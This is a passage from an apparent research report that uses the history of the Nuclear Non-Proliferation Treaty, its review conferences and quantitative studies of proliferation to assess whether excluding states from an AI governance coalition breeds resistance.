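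Writers on AI have drawn a lesson about fairness from the Baruch Plan. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the plan's failure to a wider set of causes, namely Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. This account fits the archives better. The Soviet government may well have been right that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, but nothing in Holloway's documents suggests that a fairer plan would have stopped the Soviet programme.

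Britain comes closer to the pattern that critics of exclusion describe. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent, which in effect gave Britain, the junior partner, a veto. In August 1946 American law barred sharing atomic secrets with foreign countries, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. An official who attended an earlier meeting recalled Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, saying that he did not want any successor to be talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him. Humiliation plainly played some part. But Clement Attlee, the prime minister, had already argued in August 1945, while he still hoped for cooperation, that the only answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. Exclusion probably made the British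 programme slower and more expensive without creating the wish for one. The programme also helped Britain regain American cooperation, which resumed in 1958, the year after Britain first tested hydrogen bombs.

### The bargain of 1968

By the mid-1960s both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. China's first test in 1964 had alarmed Washington, and Moscow wanted to prevent West Germany and Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021), a former American non-proliferation diplomat, notes in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* that the treaty drafts the Americans and Soviets put forward in Geneva contained no obligation to disarm. The obligation was added later because the states without the bomb insisted on it, and Scheinman describes it as the counterweight to their pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons.

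The core of the final treaty is in four articles:

- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them.
- Article II forbids all other members to receive or make them.
- Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.
- Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

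The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. Article III requires the other members to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but does not require this of the five.

Besides Article VI, the states without nuclear weapons won stronger wording on peaceful uses, conferences every five years to review the treaty, and an initial term of 25 years instead of the permanent treaty the superpowers had wanted. They failed to get a deadline for disarmament or a binding guarantee against nuclear attack. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also veto any amendment.

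The negotiations are a rough test of whether states that help make a rule then commit to it. Eight non-aligned states sat on the Geneva committee that discussed the drafts, and all pressed for a better balance of duties. Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden had ratified by the end of 1970, and Sweden gave up its own weapons programme. Egypt ratified in 1981, Burma joined in 1992 and Brazil in 1998, but India never joined. All eight had the same access to the talks, so something else must explain the difference between Mexico and India. Favoured status did not guarantee membership either, since France and China stayed out until 1992 even though the treaty recognised their arsenals.

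### India

In 1967, India's delegate in Geneva spoke of "atomic apartheid." His government objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would bar unarmed states from getting the bomb while the five nuclear powers kept adding to their stockpiles. India had lost a war to China in 1962, and it had asked the great powers for protection but received none that it considered adequate. It refused to sign the treaty, and in May 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian work.

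Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister who soon became foreign minister, made the best-known statement of the grievance in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an article in *Foreign Affairs* after India's weapons tests of May 1998. He argued that the NPT's members had made a discriminatory order permanent when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He asked why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five nuclear-weapon states safer. He also made a security argument, describing India as outside anyone's nuclear umbrella and located between a nuclear-armed China and a Pakistan that China had helped.

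On the day of the first tests, Prime Minister Vajpayee had relied almost entirely on the second argument in a private letter to President Clinton, soon published in the American press. The letter cited China's aggression in 1962 and Pakistan's covert weapons. It is better evidence of motive than an article for foreign readers, though Vajpayee also had reason to choose an argument that Clinton would find respectable. Scheinman likewise thinks India wanted the bomb mainly to counterbalance China and restrain Pakistan, and secondarily for prestige.

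Security does not explain the timing of India's tests very well, though. Scott Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), pointed out that India did not test until ten years after China, and that Indian leaders spent much of that time arguing among themselves. He gave more weight to lobbying by nuclear scientists and to Indira Gandhi's need for domestic support. When India tested again in 1998, a nationalist party that had promised to make it a nuclear-weapon state had just taken office.

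Tighter rules may also have hurried India into testing. In 1996 negotiators in Geneva finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and India, which had a veto there, blocked it because it set no timetable for disarmament. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty could not take effect until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it, so New Delhi expected growing pressure to join. A government that wants to keep an option open has reason to use it before a new rule closes it. This mechanism is more specific than resentment, and it would affect even a state that did not care about its dignity. A small group that announces strict limits on AI some years ahead gives outsiders the same reason to hurry.

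Pakistan tested nuclear weapons two weeks after India did. For years it had said that it would sign the NPT if India did, which suggests that its quarrel was with India rather than with the privileges the treaty gives the five recognised nuclear states.

### The suppliers' club

In response to India's 1974 nuclear test, seven of the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting privately in London. In 1978 they published guidelines on what they would sell and on what terms. The group, known at first as the London Club, became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Most countries that bought nuclear technology had no part in writing its rules. Developing countries protested that a closed group was narrowing the right to peaceful technology that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them, and talks at the IAEA in the 1980s on assured supply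 ended without agreement.

Nevertheless, the controls worked fairly well. Carl Robichaud, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, counts them among the measures that raised the cost, time and risk of building a bomb, alongside security guarantees for allies and the threat of sanctions or attack. After 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, although the CIA had predicted that ten more countries could do so. The suppliers did not need the buyers' approval because they controlled the goods, which makes this a clear example of what Lloyd Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

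The Nuclear Suppliers Group's treatment of India comes close to separating the effect of benefits from the effect of a vote. In 2008 the group allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, although India had not signed the NPT and did not belong to the group. In return, India placed its civilian reactors, but not its military ones, under IAEA inspection, kept to its moratorium on testing and brought its export controls into line with the group's. India thus cooperated a good deal in exchange for fuel and technology, without any decision rights, though it did not disarm. But it also wanted a seat. It applied for membership in 2016 and lobbied hard against opposition led by China, which suggests that India saw membership as more than a formality.

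### Argentina and Brazil

Argentine diplomats dismissed the NPT as the disarmament of the disarmed. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, one of Brazil's leading diplomats, argued that it would freeze the world's distribution of power. Neither country signed, and both built nuclear programmes outside it. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had secretly built a plant to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for bombs. Brazil's armed forces ran their own programme alongside the civilian one, without international inspection.

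Foreign export controls probably contributed. The United States tightened its nuclear export law in 1978 and held up fuel for both countries, and each concluded that it needed its own supply. The two governments were also rivals, and both had ruling military officers who wanted national control of advanced technology. It is uncertain whether either meant to build a weapon, and Scheinman refers only to "presumed" weapons programmes.

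Both countries then changed course, although the treaty's terms stayed the same. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their presidents visited each other's secret plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect one another. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995, three months before the indefinite extension that Singh found intolerable, and Brazil joined in 1998, three years after the extension. If the treaty's inequality had been Brazil's main reason for staying out, the extension should have made it less willing to join. Democratic government, easier relations between the neighbours and a desire for trade and technology explain the change better.

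Brazil kept its grievance but began using it to justify refusing further obligations. Its congress approved accession on the understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective steps to disarm. After discovering that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from ordinary inspections, the IAEA had drawn up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Brazil has refused to sign it, and its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out any extension of its obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament.

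Brazil might resist the Additional Protocol even if the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had disarmed faster, because it has other motives. It wants to protect the design of its uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and in 2004 it did not let IAEA inspectors see them in full. Its navy is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Argentina, which has complained less about disarmament in recent decades, has not signed either, partly because the two countries prefer to act together.

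Inclusion also had drawbacks. Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994 and Brazil in 1996, and the group decides by consensus. When it tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology in 2011, several members wanted to require buyers to have the Additional Protocol. The final text also accepted, for the time being, a regional inspection system like the one Argentina and Brazil share as an alternative. Newcomers with a veto had softened the rule, which is what supporters of small groups fear. But the group kept two states with enrichment technology inside its export rules, and Brazil might well have sold more freely had it stayed out.

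### The review conferences

At the NPT's review conferences every member has a say, and custom requires consensus, so any one of them can block the final document. Seven of the eleven conferences have ended without an agreed review:

| Conference | Main disputes |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Disarmament and a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1990 | Disarmament, a test ban and guarantees against nuclear attack |
| 1995 | The five's record on disarmament, though members agreed to extend the treaty |
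| 2005 | Past promises to disarm, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2015 | A Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | Iran |

The early failures fit the theory that broken promises lead to obstruction. In *NPT Review Conference 2026*, IDSA, an Indian defence institute, blames the 1990 failure on disagreements over disarmament, stalled talks on a test ban and the lack of guarantees. The three latest failures fit the theory less well because, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue. Two of the three states most responsible, the United States in 2015 and Russia in 2022, are among the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty favours.

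The 2026 NPT Review Conference closed on 22 May after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the last draft because he saw no consensus for it. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on a line stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), also names Iran as the primary cause but doubts that the conference would otherwise have succeeded. A fallback proposal to adopt only the paragraphs on improving the review process also failed after Russia, China and Iran opposed it. The full draft would have required the nuclear powers to discuss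 their national reports in person with the other members.

The disarmament grievance was still present. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels with one another, worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last versions. The cuts included a pledge of no first use and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks that the public clashes of 2015 and 2022 masked wide disappointment with weak drafts. If so, the regional disputes may have spared aggrieved states from deciding whether to block. But those states did not block in 2026, and six of them (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand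 and South Africa) complained afterwards that the nuclear powers had been less flexible than the states without nuclear weapons.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that all the parties had found the process transparent and inclusive and felt that the others had heard and respected their views. Adan had predicted that countries would commit if they took part and felt valued. In New York they reportedly did both but still went home without an agreement, because the main dispute was over substance. Nakamitsu also told the five nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation duties if the five neglected their own. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* similarly argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked obligations as separate. Both are warnings about the future, since the treaty remains in force and no non-nuclear member left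 it in response to the third failure in a row.

### The ban treaty

Frustration with the review conferences produced a separate treaty in 2017. After a campaign by activists and by Austria, Mexico and other states, 122 governments voted in New York to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members without exception. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies boycotted the talks. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and had 69 parties by 2023. *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Gibbons, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) describes the injustices of the nuclear order as part of the motive for the treaty.

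The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons creates a rival set of rules, but it is an unusual kind of defection because its members have stayed in the NPT and accepted a stricter prohibition than the one they complained about. They hope to shame the nuclear powers but do not expect to compel them. According to Scheinman, none of the signatories has nuclear weapons or relies on an American guarantee, so the treaty binds only states that had already renounced nuclear weapons. Gibbons and Herzog think that ignoring it could damage the great powers' credibility and their relations with the Global South. Since the treaty's members do not want to build weapons, they would probably respond by giving less help in enforcing other rules.

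### Refusing new duties or building the bomb

Gibbons and colleagues count more than thirty states that began nuclear weapons programmes and ten that succeeded. Of the states that built the bomb after 1968, only India made the inequality of the nuclear order a central public argument. Scheinman argues that security considerations best explain the known cases and that the great powers' failure to disarm explains none of them. Iran and North Korea sped up their secret programmes in the 1990s and 2000s, while the American and Russian stockpiles were shrinking. Scheinman admits that there are too few cases to settle much, and statisticians disagree over how much the NPT restrained other states.

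Refusals of new duties are much more common. Scheinman finds no direct evidence that progress on disarmament slows proliferation, but he does find that a lack of progress hinders new non-proliferation measures, because states without the bomb withhold support as leverage. Proposals to make the Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear trade, discourage states from abusing the right to leave the treaty, and limit the spread of enrichment technology have stalled for years. Opponents say they should not take on more duties until the five recognized nuclear-weapon states do what they promised in 1968.

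Scheinman is a former American official and gives one side's view. By calling this "leverage," he implies that the grievance is partly a bargaining position. A government that sincerely thinks the bargain unfair may also welcome a principled reason to protect its centrifuges.

The six states that complained together in 2026 have voiced the same grievance jointly since 1998. None has a nuclear weapon, and South Africa dismantled its own before joining the NPT. Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have accepted stricter inspections by bringing the Additional Protocol into force, but Brazil and Egypt have not. Both of these states also had a more specific interest in refusing. Egypt, for example, will not accept stricter inspections while its neighbour Israel stays outside the NPT. The shared grievance seems to have made refusal easier to justify to the world, and perhaps to the governments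 themselves, but not to have been enough to cause it.

By Robichaud's figure, about 140 states have accepted the protocol. Several dozen have not, but many of these have hardly any nuclear material and few officials to handle the paperwork, so their absence reflects limited capacity more than resentment.

Enforcement provides a clearer case of withheld help. In June 2010 Brazil and Turkey voted against new UN sanctions on Iran. They had just brokered a compromise with Tehran, which the great powers rejected. Brazil had a seat on the Security Council but no veto, and its president publicly criticized the permanent members' conduct. The sanctions passed by twelve votes to two, and Brazil then applied them. Its objection denied the coalition a show of unity but, as far as anyone can tell, had little other effect. The result might have been different if the sanctions had depended on Brazil's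 customs service.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz found that scholars compare AI to nuclear technology for several purposes that do not require the two to be alike. They use the comparison to find concepts for thinking about rivalry, to warn against approaches that failed, and to make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish. Warnings about exclusion belong with the lessons from failure, which are hard to test because there was only one nuclear age, as some of the works in her review acknowledge. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a fairer treaty.

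Her review also contains support for starting with a few states. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. On that account, the agreement of the two strongest states came first and the consent of the rest was secondary. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states risks dividing the world into ranks, as critics say the nuclear regime did. Their proposal, NPT+, would combine limited spread of advanced AI with rules for its use and shared benefits, so it would keep the inequality and try to compensate for it.

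Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the model altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They see no AI equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a club of chip suppliers could do less alone than the nuclear suppliers could, and would need more help from the countries that chips pass through. Mild non-cooperation of the kind the nuclear regime could withstand would then do more harm. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think that the concentration of chip production still gives governments real leverage, but they grant that chips are harder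 to detect than radioactive material and that anyone can copy a trained model once it is out.

Their second objection is that AI is useful across the whole economy, while nuclear technology mostly is not. This changes the bargain that a coalition could offer. The NPT could promise reactors in exchange for giving up bombs because a country could have reactors without bombs, although India's use of a Canadian reactor showed that the two were hard to keep separate. With frontier AI, the same model may help to design medicines and to attack computer networks. Sharing the benefits would mean either handing over the dangerous capability or providing access that the supplier can cut off, and a government that depended on such access would still have cause for complaint. Exclusion would also do more harm than in the nuclear case, since most countries never wanted the bomb and nearly all want AI.

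Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude weapon transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. An excluded government could therefore gain something from an AI programme that never caught up, so more governments might try. Each would be less dangerous than a new nuclear power, unless a breakthrough in superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting advantage. Horowitz and Kahn allow for that possibility but call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. They recommend modelling AI governance on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which have nearly universal membership, rather than on the IAEA. They choose these bodies because they suit a widely available technology, but this model would also give most states a seat.

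Robichaud is more hopeful about the comparison, because nuclear rules that began weak grew stronger. Strengthening them took about three decades and several shocks, including India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. The world could tolerate Brazil's long refusal to accept the Additional Protocol because Brazil was not trying to build a bomb and the technology was changing slowly. If the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls tenfold every two years, as estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest, a similar dispute over inspecting data centres would have to be settled much sooner to do as little harm.

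## Statistical studies of the NPT, disarmament and proliferation

National histories show that governments complained about the nuclear order and that most had other reasons for what they did. These histories can't show how often the complaint made a difference. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many states over many years. Much of the debate concerns the linkage hypothesis, which holds that other states support non-proliferation less when the five recognised nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm.

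The hypothesis concerns unkept disarmament promises more than exclusion from decisions. A government could resent the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states without wanting any say over them, but the two grievances usually occur together. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, writes that much of the developing world sees the regime's problems as overwhelmingly about the fairness of its norms, rules and procedures, and that equity is more central to hardly any other security regime. If unfairness has measurable effects anywhere in international security, they should appear in this regime.

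### Knopf's analysis of the link

Commentators had long disagreed about whether nuclear disarmament encourages nonproliferation, with each side treating its answer as obvious. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) tried to collect every argument on both sides and work out what evidence would bear on each. He weighed the arguments but did not run a statistical test.

The Belfer Center's summary for policymakers, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes direct from indirect links. In a direct link, the policies of a nuclear-armed state cause another state to seek the bomb. In an indirect link, a state that doesn't want the bomb refuses to help enforce nonproliferation rules because the nuclear powers have not disarmed, which makes it easier for someone else to build one. Critics mostly reply that there is no link, because other factors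 drive proliferation. Some fear a reverse link, in which American cuts weaken the guarantees that protect allies, and an ally builds its own weapons.

Knopf groups the possible causes under security, the regime's institutions and bargaining, norms about nuclear weapons, domestic politics, and the psychology of individual decision-makers. Each can be used to argue for or against a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. For example, a government worried about its neighbour may not care about the five arsenals unless the neighbour is one of the five, as China is for India. Knopf reasons that since "no link" can't be true everywhere, some link probably exists and varies in strength. That is sound but doesn't establish much, because a link that affected three governments out of 180 would be enough to make the conclusion true.

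Knopf finds the fairness argument, which Brazil has cited in refusing the Additional Protocol, the most potent. According to research, unequal treatment and broken bargains can provoke strong emotional responses. He thinks these responses could lead some states to withhold cooperation even though the spread of nuclear weapons would harm them too. L would then be negative in the inequality set out earlier.

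After weighing the arguments, he expects signs of commitment to disarmament to strengthen support for non-proliferation, but calls the likely impact "modest" because many other things affect what states do. He does not estimate the size of the effect.

### Kroenig's test of arsenal size

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, looked for the link in data. He took the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and examined whether it was related to several kinds of behaviour by other states:

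- exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons
- giving sensitive nuclear assistance to states without the bomb
- voting on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council

He found no evidence of a relationship with any of them. The result held when he measured American weapons in other ways and when he analyzed parts of the data separately. He concluded that security, economic and political factors drive these decisions and that American nuclear policy has little influence on them.

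The results on pursuit and acquisition mainly count against the direct link, which many advocates of disarmament don't defend. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, has called it a straw man. It quotes the analyst David Shorr, who says he knows nobody who thinks cuts would spontaneously change the minds of Iranian or North Korean leaders. Shorr argues that cuts would stop American policy from being the main topic of non-proliferation diplomacy and shift attention to the states seeking the bomb.

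The Security Council votes are more relevant to that claim, but they are a crude measure of help. Only fifteen states sit on the Council at a time, five of them the nuclear-weapon states, and sponsors seldom call a vote they expect to lose. Much enforcement happens in customs services and export-licensing offices. The 2010 vote on Iran does fit Kroenig's result. In April the United States and Russia had signed a new treaty to cut their deployed weapons, yet Brazil and Turkey voted against the sanctions in June.

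Knopf argued in a 2013 Belfer Center brief that arsenal size is the wrong thing to measure, because states without nuclear weapons care more about policies that suggest the five recognised nuclear powers intend to keep theirs indefinitely. The 2000 review conference approved thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, and he thinks American ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty would be an especially strong signal. He also led a project on states under American protection. These states tended to judge that protection by their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and the channels for consultation, and paid little attention to the number of warheads.

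If Knopf is right, we would expect Kroenig's result, so it doesn't count against Knopf. But this also makes Knopf's version harder to refute, because someone has to specify in advance which signals should matter. US ratification of the test ban would be a good candidate, but the United States signed the treaty in 1996 and has never ratified it, so nobody can compare behaviour before and after.

Statistical tests also have little variation to use. The size of the American arsenal in any year is the same for every other state, so Kroenig's main explanatory variable has at most 67 yearly values however many countries he includes. The arsenal rose to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to about 5,000 by 2011, and the effects of such a slow change are easy to confuse with those of other changes over the same decades.

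Weapons programmes are also rare. Suppose states start six per decade on average, independently of one another, and serious disarmament would cut this to four. Even without disarmament, about 29 per cent of decades would have four or fewer by chance. A modest effect of the kind Knopf expects could therefore exist without showing up in the data.

### Selection bias and the effect of membership

Other studies examine whether joining the NPT restrains states at all. More than 190 countries have joined and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the first of two essays from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Optimists argue that the treaty helps by reducing uncertainty about what other states are doing.

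CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives a tally by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu of 13 earlier quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies disagree partly because secrecy leaves researchers unsure when many programmes began or ended, or whether some existed. There are so few cases that interpreting one or two differently can change the result.

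A deeper problem is that states choose whether to join. If the ones that never wanted the bomb join most readily, members will build fewer bombs even if the treaty does nothing. This is selection bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 countries out of 100 want the bomb and all 20 pursue it, whether or not they are members:

| | Want the bomb and pursue it | Don't want it | Share pursuing it |
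|---|---|---|---|
| 80 members | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| 20 non-members | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Non-members are sixteen times as likely to pursue the bomb, although by construction the treaty has no effect.

The CSIS essay describes three types of state that join the NPT. Some never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined reluctantly because of pressure from allies, the offer of technology or fear of becoming outcasts. Inspections and possible sanctions then kept them from building it. In the third type, later leaders want the bomb but find leaving the treaty too conspicuous. The treaty restrains only the last two types, and researchers can't reliably tell the three apart, because every government has reason to claim it never wanted the bomb. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, under American and Canadian pressure, while it was working towards a bomb.

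In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to reduce the bias. Each of their observations is one country in one year. They used each country's measured characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were very similar on this estimate and on other variables. In the matched sample, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent for members.

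Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. If two countries look alike but the leaders of one have secretly decided to build a bomb and therefore stay out of the treaty, matching wrongly attributes the difference in outcomes to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, and their checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. According to the CSIS essay, their study is the most credible statistical answer so far, but existing data may not be able to settle the question. The comparison group also shrank over time. By the end of the 1990s, only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty, and all but Cuba had nuclear weapons.

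Even if the estimate is exactly right, it measures the effect of membership, not of legitimacy. Joining brings inspections, exposure to sanctions, access to technology and some reassurance about neighbouring states, and it may also bring a belief that the rules are legitimate. Inspections and sanctions alone could explain the entire gap of 5.5 percentage points. The estimate also does not show what a fairer treaty would have achieved, because all the members without nuclear weapons accepted the same unequal terms.

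### Aid and protection

*Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014) introduced a set of studies on what governments and international bodies can do to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier work had found that states were more likely to acquire them if they had enough industry, faced an intense rivalry and received nuclear help from more advanced states. Researchers had studied policy less, and there was little systematic evidence that it mattered.

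Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states protected by a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. These states have no vote on how their protector uses its arsenal, but they receive protection and, as Knopf's research on guarantees suggests, regular consultation.

Giving states benefits may not always make them more restrained. The IAEA's technical cooperation programmes help states with peaceful nuclear technology, partly in the hope of making them less interested in weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, had a higher risk of acquiring nuclear weapons. Selection may explain some of this, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has more reason to ask for that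 kind of aid.

Nuclear power as a whole looks like less of a proliferation risk. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that although an energy programme gives a state more technical capacity to build weapons, it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. The two findings are compatible. A country that relies on foreign suppliers for its reactors can lose those suppliers if it is caught, but it keeps what its engineers have learned about making fuel. Similarly, a state can lose access to an AI model on a supplier's computers, but it keeps any copy it already has. Benefits should restrain a state more when it would lose them by breaking the agreement.

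### The threat of sanctions

Nicholas Miller also offers the main rival explanation for restraint, which is US sanctions. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, attributes much of the decline to US policy. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly.

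Sanctions have a poor reputation because they have rarely stopped a programme already under way. Miller argues that this record is misleading because leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start. A government that depends heavily on American trade or protection never begins, so its restraint doesn't appear in lists of sanctions. Only isolated, inward-looking regimes go ahead, and they are the hardest to stop. Selection therefore makes sanctions look less effective than they are, whereas it may exaggerate the effect of the NPT.

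Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up their programmes despite facing severe threats. In an ISSF roundtable on his later book, Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on American sanctions after the mid-1970s convincing.

On Miller's account, a state may obey rules it considers unjust because it would lose too much by disobeying, as one would expect from Lloyd Gruber's theory. This also makes the 5.5-point gap harder to interpret. States that depended on the United States were probably also more likely to join the NPT, so some of the restraint that Fuhrmann and Lupu attribute to the treaty could come from American pressure, unless their matching fully accounted for that dependence. Miller also expects dependent states to be more sensitive to norms that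 the United States promotes, so his measure of vulnerability may capture some of their belief in the rules as well as their fear of punishment.

His argument also gives a reason for inclusion that does not depend on grievances about votes. Sanctions deter only states that have something to lose, and a state already cut off from trade, technology and alliances has little more to fear from breaking the rules. If a coalition denied advanced chips to every outsider from the start, it could no longer use the threat of denial to influence them. The coalition would therefore do better to share benefits that it can withdraw.

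### What the numbers can say about legitimacy

The estimates put a rough limit on the damage that resentment caused. By Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, a member of the NPT had about a 99 per cent chance of not pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, even though the treaty gave it fewer rights than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Any resentment members felt therefore seldom led to a weapons programme.

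But exclusion is more likely to lead states to withhold help than to start weapons programmes, and these figures don't cover withheld help. Researchers have counted weapons programmes because they are dramatic and historians document them. To measure withheld help, they would need records of slow customs checks, unanswered requests for intelligence and licences that officials granted without looking closely.

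The Additional Protocol comes closer to what is needed. The IAEA's board agreed the model text in 1997, and NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, reports that some participants in the negotiations said they regarded adoption as voluntary. Each government's decision is public and dated. Six states have pressed the disarmament grievance together since 1998, which allows a crude comparison. Four of the six (67 per cent) have brought the protocol into force, compared with roughly three-quarters of all NPT members without nuclear weapons. The difference is not meaningful, because one more ratification would put the six above the average.

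A proper study would cover every state and count only complaints made before 1997, so that they couldn't be excuses for refusing the protocol. It would also need to control for how much nuclear material a state has, how much it depends on the United States and whether it decided together with its neighbours, as many members of the European Union did.

The NPT's unequal terms also can't explain why compliance rises and falls, because they have hardly changed since 1968. Kaplow (2014), studying violations of the non-proliferation regime, argues that where cooperation depends on reciprocity, a state's compliance depends partly on how well others have complied, and he finds strong support for this in the data. If he is right, a fair founding process would not protect an agreement for long once its members saw others cheating without consequence.

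None of these studies compares states that helped make the rule with states that didn't. Across a broader set of 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, participation in making a treaty mattered for whether states signed it, but not necessarily for whether they ratified it. Signature is the weaker commitment, because most treaties don't bind a state until it ratifies. Selection is a problem here too, since governments that already favor a treaty have more reason to send people to write it.

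## How outsiders reacted in health, trade, tax, satellites and the ozone treaty

All the NPT's members without nuclear weapons accepted the same terms, so nuclear history can't show how they would have behaved under better ones. The founders of other international regimes treated outsiders in more varied ways. Some later gave them a vote, some paid them and some threatened them. The same five questions apply to each of six cases: whom the founders shut out, what leverage the outsiders had, how they reacted, what the founders changed to win them over, and what happened next. Six cases are too few for statistical analysis, and writers on AI had already picked several of them to support a conclusion.

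### Indonesia's bird-flu samples

Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a network of laboratories that collects influenza viruses, watches for dangerous strains and recommends which ones vaccine makers should use. For half a century the network relied on custom, with no legal agreement about sharing viruses.

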